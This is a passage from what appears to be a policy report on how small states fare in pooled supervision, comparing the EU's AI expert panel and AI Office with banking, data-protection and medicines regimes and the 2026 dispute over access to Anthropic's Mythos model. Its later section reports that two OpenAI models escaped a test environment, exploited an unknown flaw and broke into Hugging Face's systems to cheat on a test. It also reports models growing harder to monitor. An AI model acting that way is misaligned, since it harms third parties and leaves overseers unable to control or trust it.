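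Governments may also benefit informally. Malta now knows of at least one Maltese citizen whom the Commission considers an expert on advanced AI, and its officials can ask that person to explain a published opinion or recommend a specialist. This could be useful in a country with few people in the field.

### Calling on the panel's experts

National authorities have a direct right to the panel's help, whatever the nationality of its members. Suppose that a Cypriot authority is investigating software that ranks job applicants and has nobody who can test whether it discriminates. Under the 2025 regulation, the procedure is as follows:

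1. The authority sends a request through the AI Office, explaining what it needs and why the help is necessary and proportionate.
2. The Office has two weeks to decide, but the period starts only when it considers the request complete. It takes into account how busy the panel is and whether experts remain available to other member states.
3. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the work and two to contribute. If the Office refuses, it has to give reasons.

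Three experts would increase the staff of a six-person authority by half, even if only for a few weeks, but would hardly make a difference to an authority of 200. So this right should be worth most to the smallest states.

The authority may have to pay for the experts' help. Under the original AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States*, the Commission was to set the fees in its rules for the panel, considering cost-effectiveness and the need for effective access. The 2025 regulation did not include any fees for member states. The Digital Omnibus then set the fees at the Commission's own rate. The amended article, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, no longer requires the Commission to consider access and includes no discount for small states.

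The price alone should not deter many authorities. At a hypothetical rate of €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000, much less than a specialist's annual salary, and the authority would pay only when it needed help. Uncertainty about whether it will be billed may be more of a nuisance, since an authority with a small budget has to know in advance.

A more serious limit is that authorities can use the panel only for market surveillance. Cyprus could not ask three members to review the AI Office's evaluation of a model merely because it doubted the result. The Office itself would also decide on the request. The panel can therefore make a small state less dependent on the companies whose products the state investigates, but it does not give the state an independent check on the Office.

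National authorities have probably had little occasion to use the procedure so far, because the panel is new and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. After that, many of the 27 member states may want help at about the same time from 60 people, most of whom have university jobs. The Office will have to choose between the states' requests while also needing the panel for its own work on models.

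## How small states fared in the pooled supervision of banks, personal data and medicines

The EU has pooled supervision in other fields for much longer than in AI. It has assessed new medicines jointly since 1995, supervised large banks together since 2014 and enforced common data-protection rules since 2018. Small states have had real influence in all three fields, but they gained it in different ways, most of which are unavailable to them in AI evaluation.

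### Banks: equal votes and borrowed inspectors

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in participating countries (113 banking groups at the start of 2025), and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. Decisions about the largest banks go through the ECB's Supervisory Board, where each country has one vote, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's on a decision about Deutsche Bank.

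The AI Board's members have equal votes too, but that Board only gives advice. A draft decision of the Supervisory Board takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. In 2025 the Supervisory Board had 27 votes: one for each of 21 countries and six for the chair, the vice-chair and four other ECB representatives. Eleven of the 21 countries were small, so together they needed only three more votes for a majority. (Denmark is the only small EU state outside the system.)

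Many decisions never reach the Supervisory Board. According to the ECB's annual report, it made 2,549 decisions about particular banks in 2025, and its heads of unit took 1,395 of them, or 55 per cent. Nearly half of all decisions were about whether someone was fit to help run a bank, so much of this work was probably routine.

The Supervisory Board took most of its own decisions in writing. Members normally get at least five working days to reply, and any three voting members can stop the procedure and put the matter on the next meeting's agenda. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could do this by themselves, but they would have needed another 11 states to stop a written vote under the AI Board's 2024 rules.

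The Supervisory Board's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often a small state has changed a decision. There is better evidence on staffing. A joint team of ECB and national officials supervises each large bank, and separate teams inspect the bank on site. The European Court of Auditors (2023) found that about two thirds of the joint teams' staff and about 90 per cent of the inspectors came from national authorities.

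The proportion had hardly changed since the system's first full year. In its 2016 audit, the European Court of Auditors reported that the ECB had led 29 of the 235 inspections carried out by October 2015 and had supplied 8 per cent of the staff. The auditors thought this surprisingly little, given that the law had put the ECB in charge.

Resource-dependence theory predicts that whoever supplies the staff will have some power over the ECB. The ECB could not compel national authorities to send staff, and the 2016 audit criticised its reliance on their goodwill. When the ECB complained that authorities had not kept their commitments, some members of the Supervisory Board replied that they had never made any and had only answered surveys about how many people were doing the work.

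But large states have more of this power than small ones. The ECB would be in serious trouble if Germany withdrew its inspectors, but it could probably manage without Malta's. A small authority gains mainly from what its staff learn in the teams and from knowing how the ECB reached its conclusions about its own country's banks.

The audits also reveal three problems that could easily recur in AI supervision.

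The ECB sorted banks into categories by size, complexity and risk. The average supervisory team had the equivalent of 43.6 full-time staff in the top category and 4.8 in the bottom one. But a bank that is minor by European standards can still wreck a small country's economy if it fails. The ECB could move such a bank to a higher category, but in 2016 the auditors found that it had done so in only a few cases. The AI Office could likewise assign too few staff to a model that has few users across the EU but runs most of Estonia's public services.

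**Exceptions for larger states.** The head of each joint team should generally not come from the bank's home country. In 2016, 18 of 123 did, all supervising Belgian, German, Spanish or Italian banks, so no small state had one of its own nationals leading the supervision of one of its banks. This is partly because Germany, Spain and Italy have many more large banks than Estonia or Cyprus. The ECB planned to correct these appointments by mid-2017.

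In February 2015 only three national authorities could supply all the skills that bank inspections required, and one lacked nearly all of them. By the 2023 audit, nine of 22 authorities were sending fewer people to the joint teams and inspections than they had promised, a shortfall of 32 full-time posts, or 4 per cent of the total. The shortfall was worst in the teams for the largest and most complex banks. Most of those banks are in larger countries, so small states were probably not the main cause.

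In 2021, the ECB could not find staff for 10 per cent of its priority inspections, but the shortfall was 26 per cent for investigations of banks' internal models, the statistical models that banks use to work out how much capital they need. These investigations are the closest thing in banking to the AI Office's work of evaluating AI models, because a specialist team examines a model that the company built and knows much better than the supervisor does.

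The ECB responded partly by hiring. It told the auditors that it had approved 43 new permanent posts for 2023 to take over inspection and model work from outside consultants (ECB, 2023). This made it less dependent on consultants, but national authorities remained the main source of inspectors.

Money was another difficulty. In 2015, when national authorities were offering fewer people for inspections in other countries, the Supervisory Board decided to reimburse travel costs but not salaries. Five of the seven authorities that gave the auditors an opinion wanted salaries covered too. Authorities that lend experts to the AI Office also complain that the experts' salaries are not covered.

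Bank supervisors in small states have a major advantage over their colleagues in AI because pooling left them smaller banks to supervise every day, and small authorities train their staff through this work. A Maltese official who joins an inspection in Frankfurt already knows how to read a bank's accounts, and can use what they learn there back in Valletta.

### Personal data: power that came with the companies' addresses

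Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU office leads any cross-border investigation of that company. Meta, Google, TikTok and several other technology companies have that office in Ireland, and Amazon has its main EU office in Luxembourg. These two small states therefore became the lead data protection regulators for much of the world's internet industry.

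The position brought resources as well as power. Ireland's Data Protection Commission grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to more than 200 today. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, then a record. No small state has had comparable power over an AI model.

The lead authority's power is limited because it must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and each has four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each member state has one vote. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach one, and the lead authority must follow its decision.

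The Board has used this procedure repeatedly against Ireland:

| Case and year of final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach, 2020 | up to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information for users, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising, 2023 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
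| Facebook, transfers of data to the US, 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

The Board told the Irish authority to increase the fine or impose one, and the authority then chose the amount. In the WhatsApp case and the two advertising cases, the final fine was between four and eight times the highest figure in the Irish draft.

In the advertising cases, the Board also rejected the Irish authority's view that Meta's contract with its users could justify personalised advertising, and told the authority to open a new investigation. The authority thought the Board had no right to direct its work and went to the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in January 2025.

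Small states still had power on the Data Protection Board. Malta has the same vote as France, and larger states could not have reached a two-thirds majority alone. But larger states raised more of the objections. In the case about transfers to the US, the objections to the lack of a fine came from Austria, France, Germany and Spain, none of which is small. To object, an authority needs somebody with the time to read a long draft and write a legal argument within four weeks.

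The table is also one-sided because it includes only disputes. Luxembourg's fine against Amazon did not need a binding decision from the Board. Other authorities raised no objections to Ireland's fines of €310 million against LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million against TikTok in 2025. The Irish authority may have learned what they would accept. If so, it kept its lead role but gave up some discretion.

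The most impressive use of these rules by a small state came from Norway, which has about five and a half million people. Norway applies the GDPR without being in the EU, and its authority sits on the Data Protection Board but cannot vote. Even so, it changed what Meta could do across Europe:

1. In July 2023 the Norwegian authority used an emergency power to ban Meta's personalised advertising in Norway for three months, unless users had agreed to it. Any national authority can take such a measure on its own territory.
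2. In September it asked the Board for an urgent binding decision, because the emergency ban would soon expire.
3. In October the Board ordered Ireland to impose a ban covering the whole European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

Norway had no vote on the Board, and Meta's European headquarters was in Ireland. But Norway's data protection authority could build a legal case and use a procedure that obliged the Board to answer. This supports the institutionalists and also fits Hirschman's theory, since Norway had a credible alternative to waiting for Ireland.

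No national authority can ban a general-purpose AI model for three months and make the other states vote on what happens next.

### Medicines: paid work for whoever can do it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU can send a single application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and must do so for many kinds of medicine, including new cancer drugs. The EMA relies on national agencies for most of the scientific assessment. Each member state has a seat on the EMA's committee for human medicines, and two members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the work on each application. Teams from their home agencies study the company's data and draft the reports. The committee then adopts an opinion, which the Commission almost always follows when it formally decides whether to allow the medicine onto the market.

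National agencies volunteer to lead the assessment of a medicine, and the committee's chair appoints the leads. The company's location does not matter, so a team in Copenhagen can lead the assessment of an American medicine if it has the expertise and the time.

Well-staffed agencies lead most often. Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany have been prominent for years, but so has Denmark, which is smaller, and Ireland also leads regularly. Cyprus and Luxembourg have seldom led. Administrative capacity seems to matter more than population, as in Panke's survey of small states' activity.

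Britain's departure from the EU gave other national agencies a chance to take on more work. The British regulator had been one of the busiest, and in 2018 the EMA reassigned more than 370 medicines from it to agencies in the remaining countries, which had to take long-term responsibility for medicines that another team had assessed. The pool could replace even one of its most important members because many countries had people with the right training, though this took a large effort and more than a year of preparation.

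National agencies get paid for this work. For many years the EMA passed on half of the application fee, split equally between the two lead agencies. The basic fee was about €300,000 in 2020, so each agency received:

€300,000 × ½ × ½ = €75,000

This is roughly what a specialist costs for a year, and the agency earned further fees when the company later changed the product or its label. An agency that led four assessments a year could therefore pay for several scientists without asking its finance ministry for money. Since January 2025, EU law has based the payments on estimates of what the work costs.

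The payments can also widen the gap between agencies. An agency with experienced assessors wins more work and earns more money to hire people, while one without them has trouble getting started. The EMA reduced this problem in 2013 by allowing teams from several countries to share an assessment. An application has separate parts on how the company makes the medicine, on laboratory and animal studies, and on trials in patients. Malta might not be able to assess all three, but it could employ two people who are very good at assessing manufacturing and join a team led by Sweden.

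This arrangement gives a small state a voice, because whoever writes the first draft of an assessment decides which weaknesses in the data get attention, and the other committee members mostly react to that draft. The arrangement also reduces dependence, because the state has people who can check others' assessments.

### What national officials do with a seat

In banking and medicines, small states have seats on bodies that make real decisions. The political scientist Martin Weinrich studied what national officials do with such seats in *Controllers, profiteers or enablers?* (2021). Weinrich first examined the founding rules of all 37 EU agencies and found that national representatives have a stronger formal position in agencies with stronger powers.

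The AI Office breaks this pattern, because it has strong powers but no management board of member states.

States do not always use the formal power they have. Weinrich's *National Administrative Representatives' Contributions to EU Agencies' Development* drew on 47 interviews with 53 people to compare officials from three smaller and three larger member states in the agencies for the environment, medicines, maritime safety and banking rules. National representatives held most of the votes but were often passive, while the Commission's representatives shaped the agenda. Building a majority among 27 states takes a long time, and most of the national representatives had a full-time job at home.

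National officials were most likely to resist when a decision threatened to overload their own offices. Conflicts between national governments and the agency mattered mainly in politically prominent agencies. The officials usually looked for ways to make the agency's work useful at home, valued what they learned, and preferred a long search for consensus to blocking a decision. They were often willing to let the agency take on more tasks.

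The complaints and requests at the AI Board's March 2025 meeting were similar. They suggest that a small state will speak up when Brussels gives it too much to do, but may have little to say about whether a model was tested well.

Weinrich also designed a comparison of Malta, Luxembourg and Slovenia in the same four agencies. *When Do National Administrative Representatives Engage in the EU's Multi-Level Administration?* starts from the premise that officials from these countries have to stay passive in some meetings and miss others altogether. It is therefore useful to ask which meetings they choose. A Maltese official who ignores most of an agency's work but always attends when it discusses ferries may have more influence than one who attends every meeting unprepared.

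This research relies heavily on what officials say about themselves, because the minutes of agency boards normally omit voting results (Font 2015, *Policy properties and political influence in post-delegation*). Font instead surveyed national board members and used 168 replies covering 23 agencies. Font acknowledges that members might exaggerate their own countries' influence. They might also exaggerate the Commission's if they resent it. The AI Board's minutes also omit voting results, and nobody has published a comparable survey of its members.

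### Whether AI evaluation meets the same conditions

The older regimes suggest five things that help a small state gain influence. AI evaluation offers few of them.

| What helped small states | Where | Does it exist in AI model evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work of their own in the same field | Banks | No. National authorities supervise products but not the models themselves |
| Companies based in the country | Personal data | In Ireland, but the Commission still leads every case |
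| A right to force a collective decision | Personal data | No |
| Payment for national experts' work | Medicines | Only for outside experts whom the Commission hires |
| A narrow specialism that others need | Medicines | Possibly, for example testing in a national language |

A small authority can still learn something relevant from its work on products. An official who has investigated a hiring tool for discrimination knows how to design a fair comparison and question a company's statistics. But finding out whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon takes different knowledge and different access. The nearest equivalent to a Maltese supervisor's everyday work on small banks would be regular testing of models whose weights anyone can download. Malta could start this without permission from Brussels. It would need computers and at least a few specialists, and the results would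 reveal little about the most advanced closed models.

A narrow specialism looks more promising, such as tests in Estonian or tests of attacks on digital government services. Medicines regulation suggests that a very small team can be useful if it does one part of the job well. But a medicines agency that specialises can expect regular applications in its field, whereas the Office has no duty to test any model in Estonian and might ask for such a test only once in three years.

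A company can't sell a new medicine without approval, so applications keep arriving and each one brings a fee. But a developer can release an AI model without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it. Evaluations are optional and could be rare, and developers pay no application fees that could support a team in Tallinn.

Small states are also farther from the companies they would supervise in AI than in banking. Large European banks have their headquarters, staff and records in the countries whose authorities help to supervise them. Most developers of the most advanced AI models are in the United States or China, and the main exception, Mistral, is in France. No small state has local engineers who built such a model or former employees who could join the regulator. Several of the American companies have offices in Dublin, but these handle sales and legal affairs, so a regulator would learn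 little there about how a model works.

A small state can still influence companies that have their headquarters abroad. Denmark assesses American medicines and Ireland regulates American social networks, because EU law gives national authorities a share of the work in those fields, while it gives the supervision of AI models to the Commission.

The Commission makes the final decision on medicines as well as AI, so the difference lies at least partly in who prepares that decision. For medicines, national experts write the assessment and a committee of the member states adopts it before the Commission decides. The Commission could reject the committee's opinion, but it would need a good explanation. In AI, the Office controls all the preparatory work, and the AI Board has no assessment of its own to compare with the Office's.

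Governments have refused to give the Commission such a role before. Schout (2018), in *EU agencies after 25 years*, reports that after fierce negotiations they gave bank supervision to the ECB because they did not trust the Commission with it. Some of the officials Schout interviewed feared the Commission's growing power, and others thought it would make supervision political. In AI, governments accepted the Commission as sole supervisor of the models. Ireland's record on data protection probably helped persuade them, since many had complained that its national authority was slow and lenient with companies that affected everyone. Central enforcement avoids relying on one national authority, but it also removes the only arrangement under which small states have led major cases against technology companies.

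The medicines model would be the easiest of the three to copy. The AI Office, which can already appoint outside experts, could ask a team from a small state to lead one part of each evaluation, pay for the work at cost, and have a second team from another country check the results. The Commission would still make the decision. The main obstacle is that hardly any small state has a public body that has evaluated an advanced AI model, whereas the EMA, when it opened in 1995, could draw on national agencies that had been assessing medicines for decades.

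## Access to frontier models in 2026 and the limits of Brussels' own capacity

Joint evaluation is useful to Malta only if Brussels can get access to the models. In 2026 the EU spent five months seeking access to a model made by the American developer Anthropic. No small member state has publicly reported getting access to it alone, and the largest member states did little better.

### The dispute over Mythos

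In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access through Project Glasswing to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also tested Mythos and published its assessment on 13 April. Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc's cybersecurity* reports that the first group given access included no organisations based in the EU.

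The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times without agreeing on access, the technology news site The Next Web reported. On 6 May the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the talks had not led to access. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its own model for finding security flaws, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU gained access to an OpenAI cyber model that month, according to the Korean news site Digital Today.

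At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco, and Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic had also told the EU that it needed the US government's approval, so the Commission was already talking to Washington.

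On 12 June, after US officials learned of a way around the safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality on shared cloud servers, so it switched off both models worldwide (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). A few early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept an older preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

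The order probably interrupted negotiations over access that ENISA did not yet have, although The Next Web and Constantin both describe the order as cutting the agency off. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency could not yet use the model.

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Fable 5 returned to the general public, but Mythos 5 went only to approved US organisations at first. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

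ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, such as looking for weak points in European networks. This differs from an AI Office evaluation of whether the model is safe and its developer obeys the law. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the deal, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). There is no sign that the Commission used its legal power to demand access, which it had held since 2 August, but that power may have made Anthropic more willing to agree.

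### Which governments had access of their own

| | Anthropic's Mythos | OpenAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Testing Mythos 5 by September | Access |
| Germany | Talks before the April announcement, but no test by mid-April | Named partner |
| France | No reported access | Named partner |
| Poland | No reported access | Named partner |
| 12 small member states | No reported access | None named |
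| United Kingdom | Tested the first version by April | Partner in testing |

Haeck and Clark asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI was in talks with Anthropic. This is weak evidence that Germany's size mattered, because if Anthropic had picked one of the eight at random, it would still have picked Germany one time in eight.

OpenAI's choices are more telling. In June it named France, Germany and Poland as partners, along with the EU institutions and several countries outside Europe, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). All three are among the five largest member states. There are 2,925 ways to choose three states out of 27, and only 10 of them use just the five largest:

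10 / 2,925 ≈ 0.3 per cent

So size, or something that goes with it, almost certainly mattered. But OpenAI may have named only its most prominent partners. (ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* gives a similar list without Poland.)

Some small states may have had access without announcing it. The Next Web mentions European governments that gained access through Glasswing but does not name them. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in fifteen countries, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A bank or a power company in a small state could have been among them.

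France is the clearest case of a member state with its own evaluator. In January 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria. When governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, France was the only member state to join in its own name, alongside the EU. Germany's BSI has technical specialists who could discuss Mythos with its developers, but its main job is cybersecurity. Other countries may have smaller teams. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "emerging" evaluation know-how in the member states but names no institute.

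France's own institute did not clearly get it access to Mythos. The institute probably makes France a more useful partner, since a developer that shares a model with competent testers may get useful findings back. Malta could offer Anthropic little in return, except perhaps testing in Maltese.

### What national authorities knew, and when

Anthropic was in touch with the BSI about Mythos a few weeks before the announcement in April. The BSI could not test the model, but its president, Claudia Plattner, said the conversations gave it "meaningful insight" into how Mythos worked. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said that without technical details it was hard to verify the impact of the flaws the model had found. If the Netherlands, with about 18 million people and a capable administration, could not judge the danger from outside, Malta was very unlikely to manage it.

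This fits the institutionalists' expectation that the gap between large and small states will be widest in informal contacts. Germany got an early conversation although no rule entitled it to one, and it had no obligation to share what it learned with anyone else.

It is less clear what the Commission told national authorities. In May OpenAI said it had begun contacting member states itself, so some governments may have heard about its model from the company before they heard from Brussels. On 9 July the Council sent national delegations the Commission's Action Plan, which contains no test results for Mythos. The AI Board next met in September, when ENISA's testing had begun or was about to begin.

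Small states have a formal advantage at ENISA that they lack at the AI Office. Every member state has a seat on ENISA's management board, so Cyprus can at least ask what the agency has learned. Whether ENISA may answer depends on its deal with Anthropic. The Next Web thought that limits on sharing findings with member states were probably among the obstacles in the talks. In September, Anthropic declined to comment on the agreement.

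### Forty people and the first questions

The AI Office's safety unit had 36 people in late July and about 40 in late September, according to Stan and to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The unit covers every advanced general-purpose model on the EU market, whereas the European Central Bank used a team of about that size, on average, for each bank in its top category.

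The comparison is a little unfair, because a large bank has branches, loan books and thousands of transactions to check, and the ECB has far more national staff on loan than the AI Office has asked for. But according to LaCasse, some of the Office's officials thought in April that it had too few staff and too little authority within the Commission to handle a major crisis.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler regards the requests as a change from the very cooperative approach of the previous year. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so it had seen both approaches. The Office also opened channels for complaints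 and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

By then it had a serious incident to deal with. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, as Stan reports. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests.

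In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. These are sensible questions, but the answers come from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profits, including Pour Demain, argued that the Commission should build the capacity to check such answers and, where necessary, move on to evaluations and fines.

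For Malta, a shortage of staff at the Office in Brussels is a separate problem from a lack of votes. If the Office has time to evaluate only two or three models a year, even a well-argued request from a national authority may have to wait. Meanwhile, a larger state with its own institute could examine the model as far as the developer allowed.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model before its release

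The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Laura Caroli, who advised the European Parliament on the Act, told Haeck and Clark that the EU was sidelined over Mythos because Anthropic had not released it on the market. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* similarly suggests that a closed preview may have kept the model outside the Act. If so, a developer can lawfully keep its most dangerous model from the AI Office as long as it does not sell it in Europe.

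There are three arguments against reading the exemption so broadly.

- The Act counts supplying a model as making it available on the market even if the supplier charges nothing, provided this is part of a commercial activity in the EU. The argument would have had little force in April, when the users were outside the EU. It becomes stronger once European organisations join a programme like Glasswing.
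- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thinks that Glasswing probably did not count as such testing.
- A model can do damage in the EU without being on sale there. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would reach a model that its developer blocks in Europe but that somebody uses to hack European systems.

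The Hugging Face break-in raises the same dispute. It began as an internal test, which suggests the exemption applies, but ended in another company's live systems. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, so it could argue that the exception for such tests does not apply. But one of the two models was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was only developing a model before release.

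The Commission's Action Plan calls for models to be evaluated before release and notes that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which developers could use to meet their duties under the code of practice. This could give European evaluators earlier access to models, but mainly with the developers' cooperation.

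The outcome matters more to Estonia than to the United States, whose government can deal directly with the companies on its territory. Estonia's rights to be consulted about an evaluation have no effect while the model falls outside the Act.

### Whether Malta or Estonia would have got more alone

Pooling did not prevent Estonia from asking Anthropic for voluntary access. Germany talked to Anthropic while the Commission was doing the same. So the fair comparison is between Estonia relying only on Brussels and Estonia also seeking access directly.

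Estonia might have had some luck getting access, because it has a strong reputation in cybersecurity and developers like to advertise respected partners. NATO also got access through Glasswing, according to Techzine, and Estonia is a member, unlike Malta, Cyprus and Ireland. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). An Estonian hospital could well benefit from that.

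But such deals let customers use a tool without necessarily giving them the deeper access needed to evaluate it. The talks also took four or five meetings and a trip to San Francisco, a small burden for the Commission but a large one for a ministry with three AI specialists.

Through a bilateral relationship, Britain's institute tested Mythos months before ENISA did, so pooling may have delayed the EU. ENISA first had to agree on safeguards for using the model, which Estonia might have done faster on its own. But when the US order came, Downing Street asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. In September the British institute reportedly lacked Mythos 5.1 as well. If Britain, with about 69 million people and a well-established evaluator, could not protect its access, Malta would not have done so either.

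Drawing general conclusions from Mythos is risky. A US order interrupted access for the EU and its closest partners at once, but the case does not show how much pooling helped, since nobody knows what terms Anthropic would have offered 27 separate governments. Most of the negotiations were secret, and a small state whose request was refused had no reason to announce it. Anthropic may also have been unusually cautious about this model. OpenAI gave the EU access to its models more readily.

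A small state can also try to create another pool. Finland and Norway, which each have fewer than six million people, led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that another 20 countries signed it and the EU backed it. This is an impressive case of agenda-setting by small states, and Norway did it without a vote in the EU. It helps that the EU commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, supports international rules. She is Finnish, although commissioners may not take instructions from their governments.

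The initiative would not have given Malta access to Mythos in 2026, because the body does not exist. Even if it existed, it would need cooperation from the United States, where the most important developers are. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", and the US government opposes international regulation. The EU renewed its push for an agreement in November after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time. For now, Malta would risk little by supporting the initiative, but it could lose a lot if it relied on it.

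### Dependence on Brussels, on large states and on the United States

Small states depend on Brussels most clearly for enforcement, where Malta could not replace the Commission however much it spent. They depend on it less for defensive cybersecurity, because a state like Malta can use models already on the market, buy help from security companies, or wait for models whose weights anyone can download. Semafor put Chinese open models less than 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A delay of up to a year is tolerable for training staff but long during an attack.

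The Commission's plans would reduce this dependence unevenly. By the end of 2026 it wants a blueprint with written criteria for giving European authorities and companies access to advanced cyber models. These criteria should help small states that lack contacts at the developers, but the blueprint will not bind developers. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also preparing a shared testing platform. Participants will have to bring their own access to a model, use their own tools and pay their own costs. A Maltese authority that cannot get access from a developer may therefore have no model to test on the platform.

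There is much less evidence that small states depend on larger member states. France and Germany did not supply them with access to Mythos, and ENISA got it through the Commission. The large states also looked to the EU for access. In April the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the EU authorities to seek access for European banks, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that large states can manage without Brussels.

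That could change once the EU starts building its own capacity. The planned evaluation centre is to draw on expertise in the member states, and the Commission is working with France and Germany on a joint initiative to develop advanced models. If French and German laboratories win most of this work, Malta may depend on their judgement even when the results are issued in the Commission's name. A laboratory in Tartu could also compete for part of the work.

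Every European state, whatever its size, depended on American companies and the American government. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and the US government could overrule it. ENISA's access to OpenAI's models gave Europe an alternative to Anthropic, but the US government could issue a similar order to OpenAI.

A state can be dependent on a foreign company or government that means it no harm. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the June order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and the fact that American customers also lost access supports this. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that the restrictions would end and called other models good enough for most work. Fable 5 did return within three weeks. Even so, the Commission warned in July that Europe could remain a user of systems that "others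 can suddenly switch off", and it wants the blueprint to include emergency plans for the next time a company or a foreign government cuts off access.

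## Small states in a possible African Union arrangement

As of the end of 2026, the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has no common evaluator of AI models, and no African country appears to have a working national one. Any account of how Seychelles would fare in joint evaluation is therefore an inference. The best evidence comes from the AU's general rules and from the regulation of medicines, which African regulators have assessed jointly for more than a decade.

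The clearest small states in the African Union are Seychelles, with well over 100,000 people, Cabo Verde with about half a million, Eswatini with 1.2 million and Lesotho with 2.3 million. Together they have about 0.3 per cent of Africa's population.

### What exists so far

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) includes three proposals that come close to joint evaluation. A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems likely to affect African societies. An advisory board would give governments research and technical help. A centre of excellence on AI safety and security would analyse risks to elections, political systems and critical infrastructure.

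None of these bodies would have the power to demand access to a model. The Ethics Board would see only the projects of groups that applied to it, and a developer in California would have no obvious reason to apply. The AU planned to create the advisory board and choose the centres in 2025 and 2026, review the strategy in 2027 and start its core projects in 2028. There is no public sign that the AU has set up the Ethics Board or chosen the safety centre.

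The Africa AI Council is further along, but it is not an AU body. It belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and donors whose board includes 42 African heads of state and an AU commissioner. The Council's job is to make recommendations, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). It first met in January 2026 (MEA Tech Watch, *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council*, 2026) and first met in person that March, at a mobile-industry trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) describes only general outcomes, such as coordinated policy and training.

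Seven of the Council's 15 members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. None is from the four small states. This isn't evidence of bias, because seven countries drawn at random from the AU's 55 would miss all four more than half the time. The other eight members sit as independents, and they include managers from Google and Microsoft. If the Council ever oversaw evaluations, it would include people from two companies whose models it might want to test, but no one from Lesotho.

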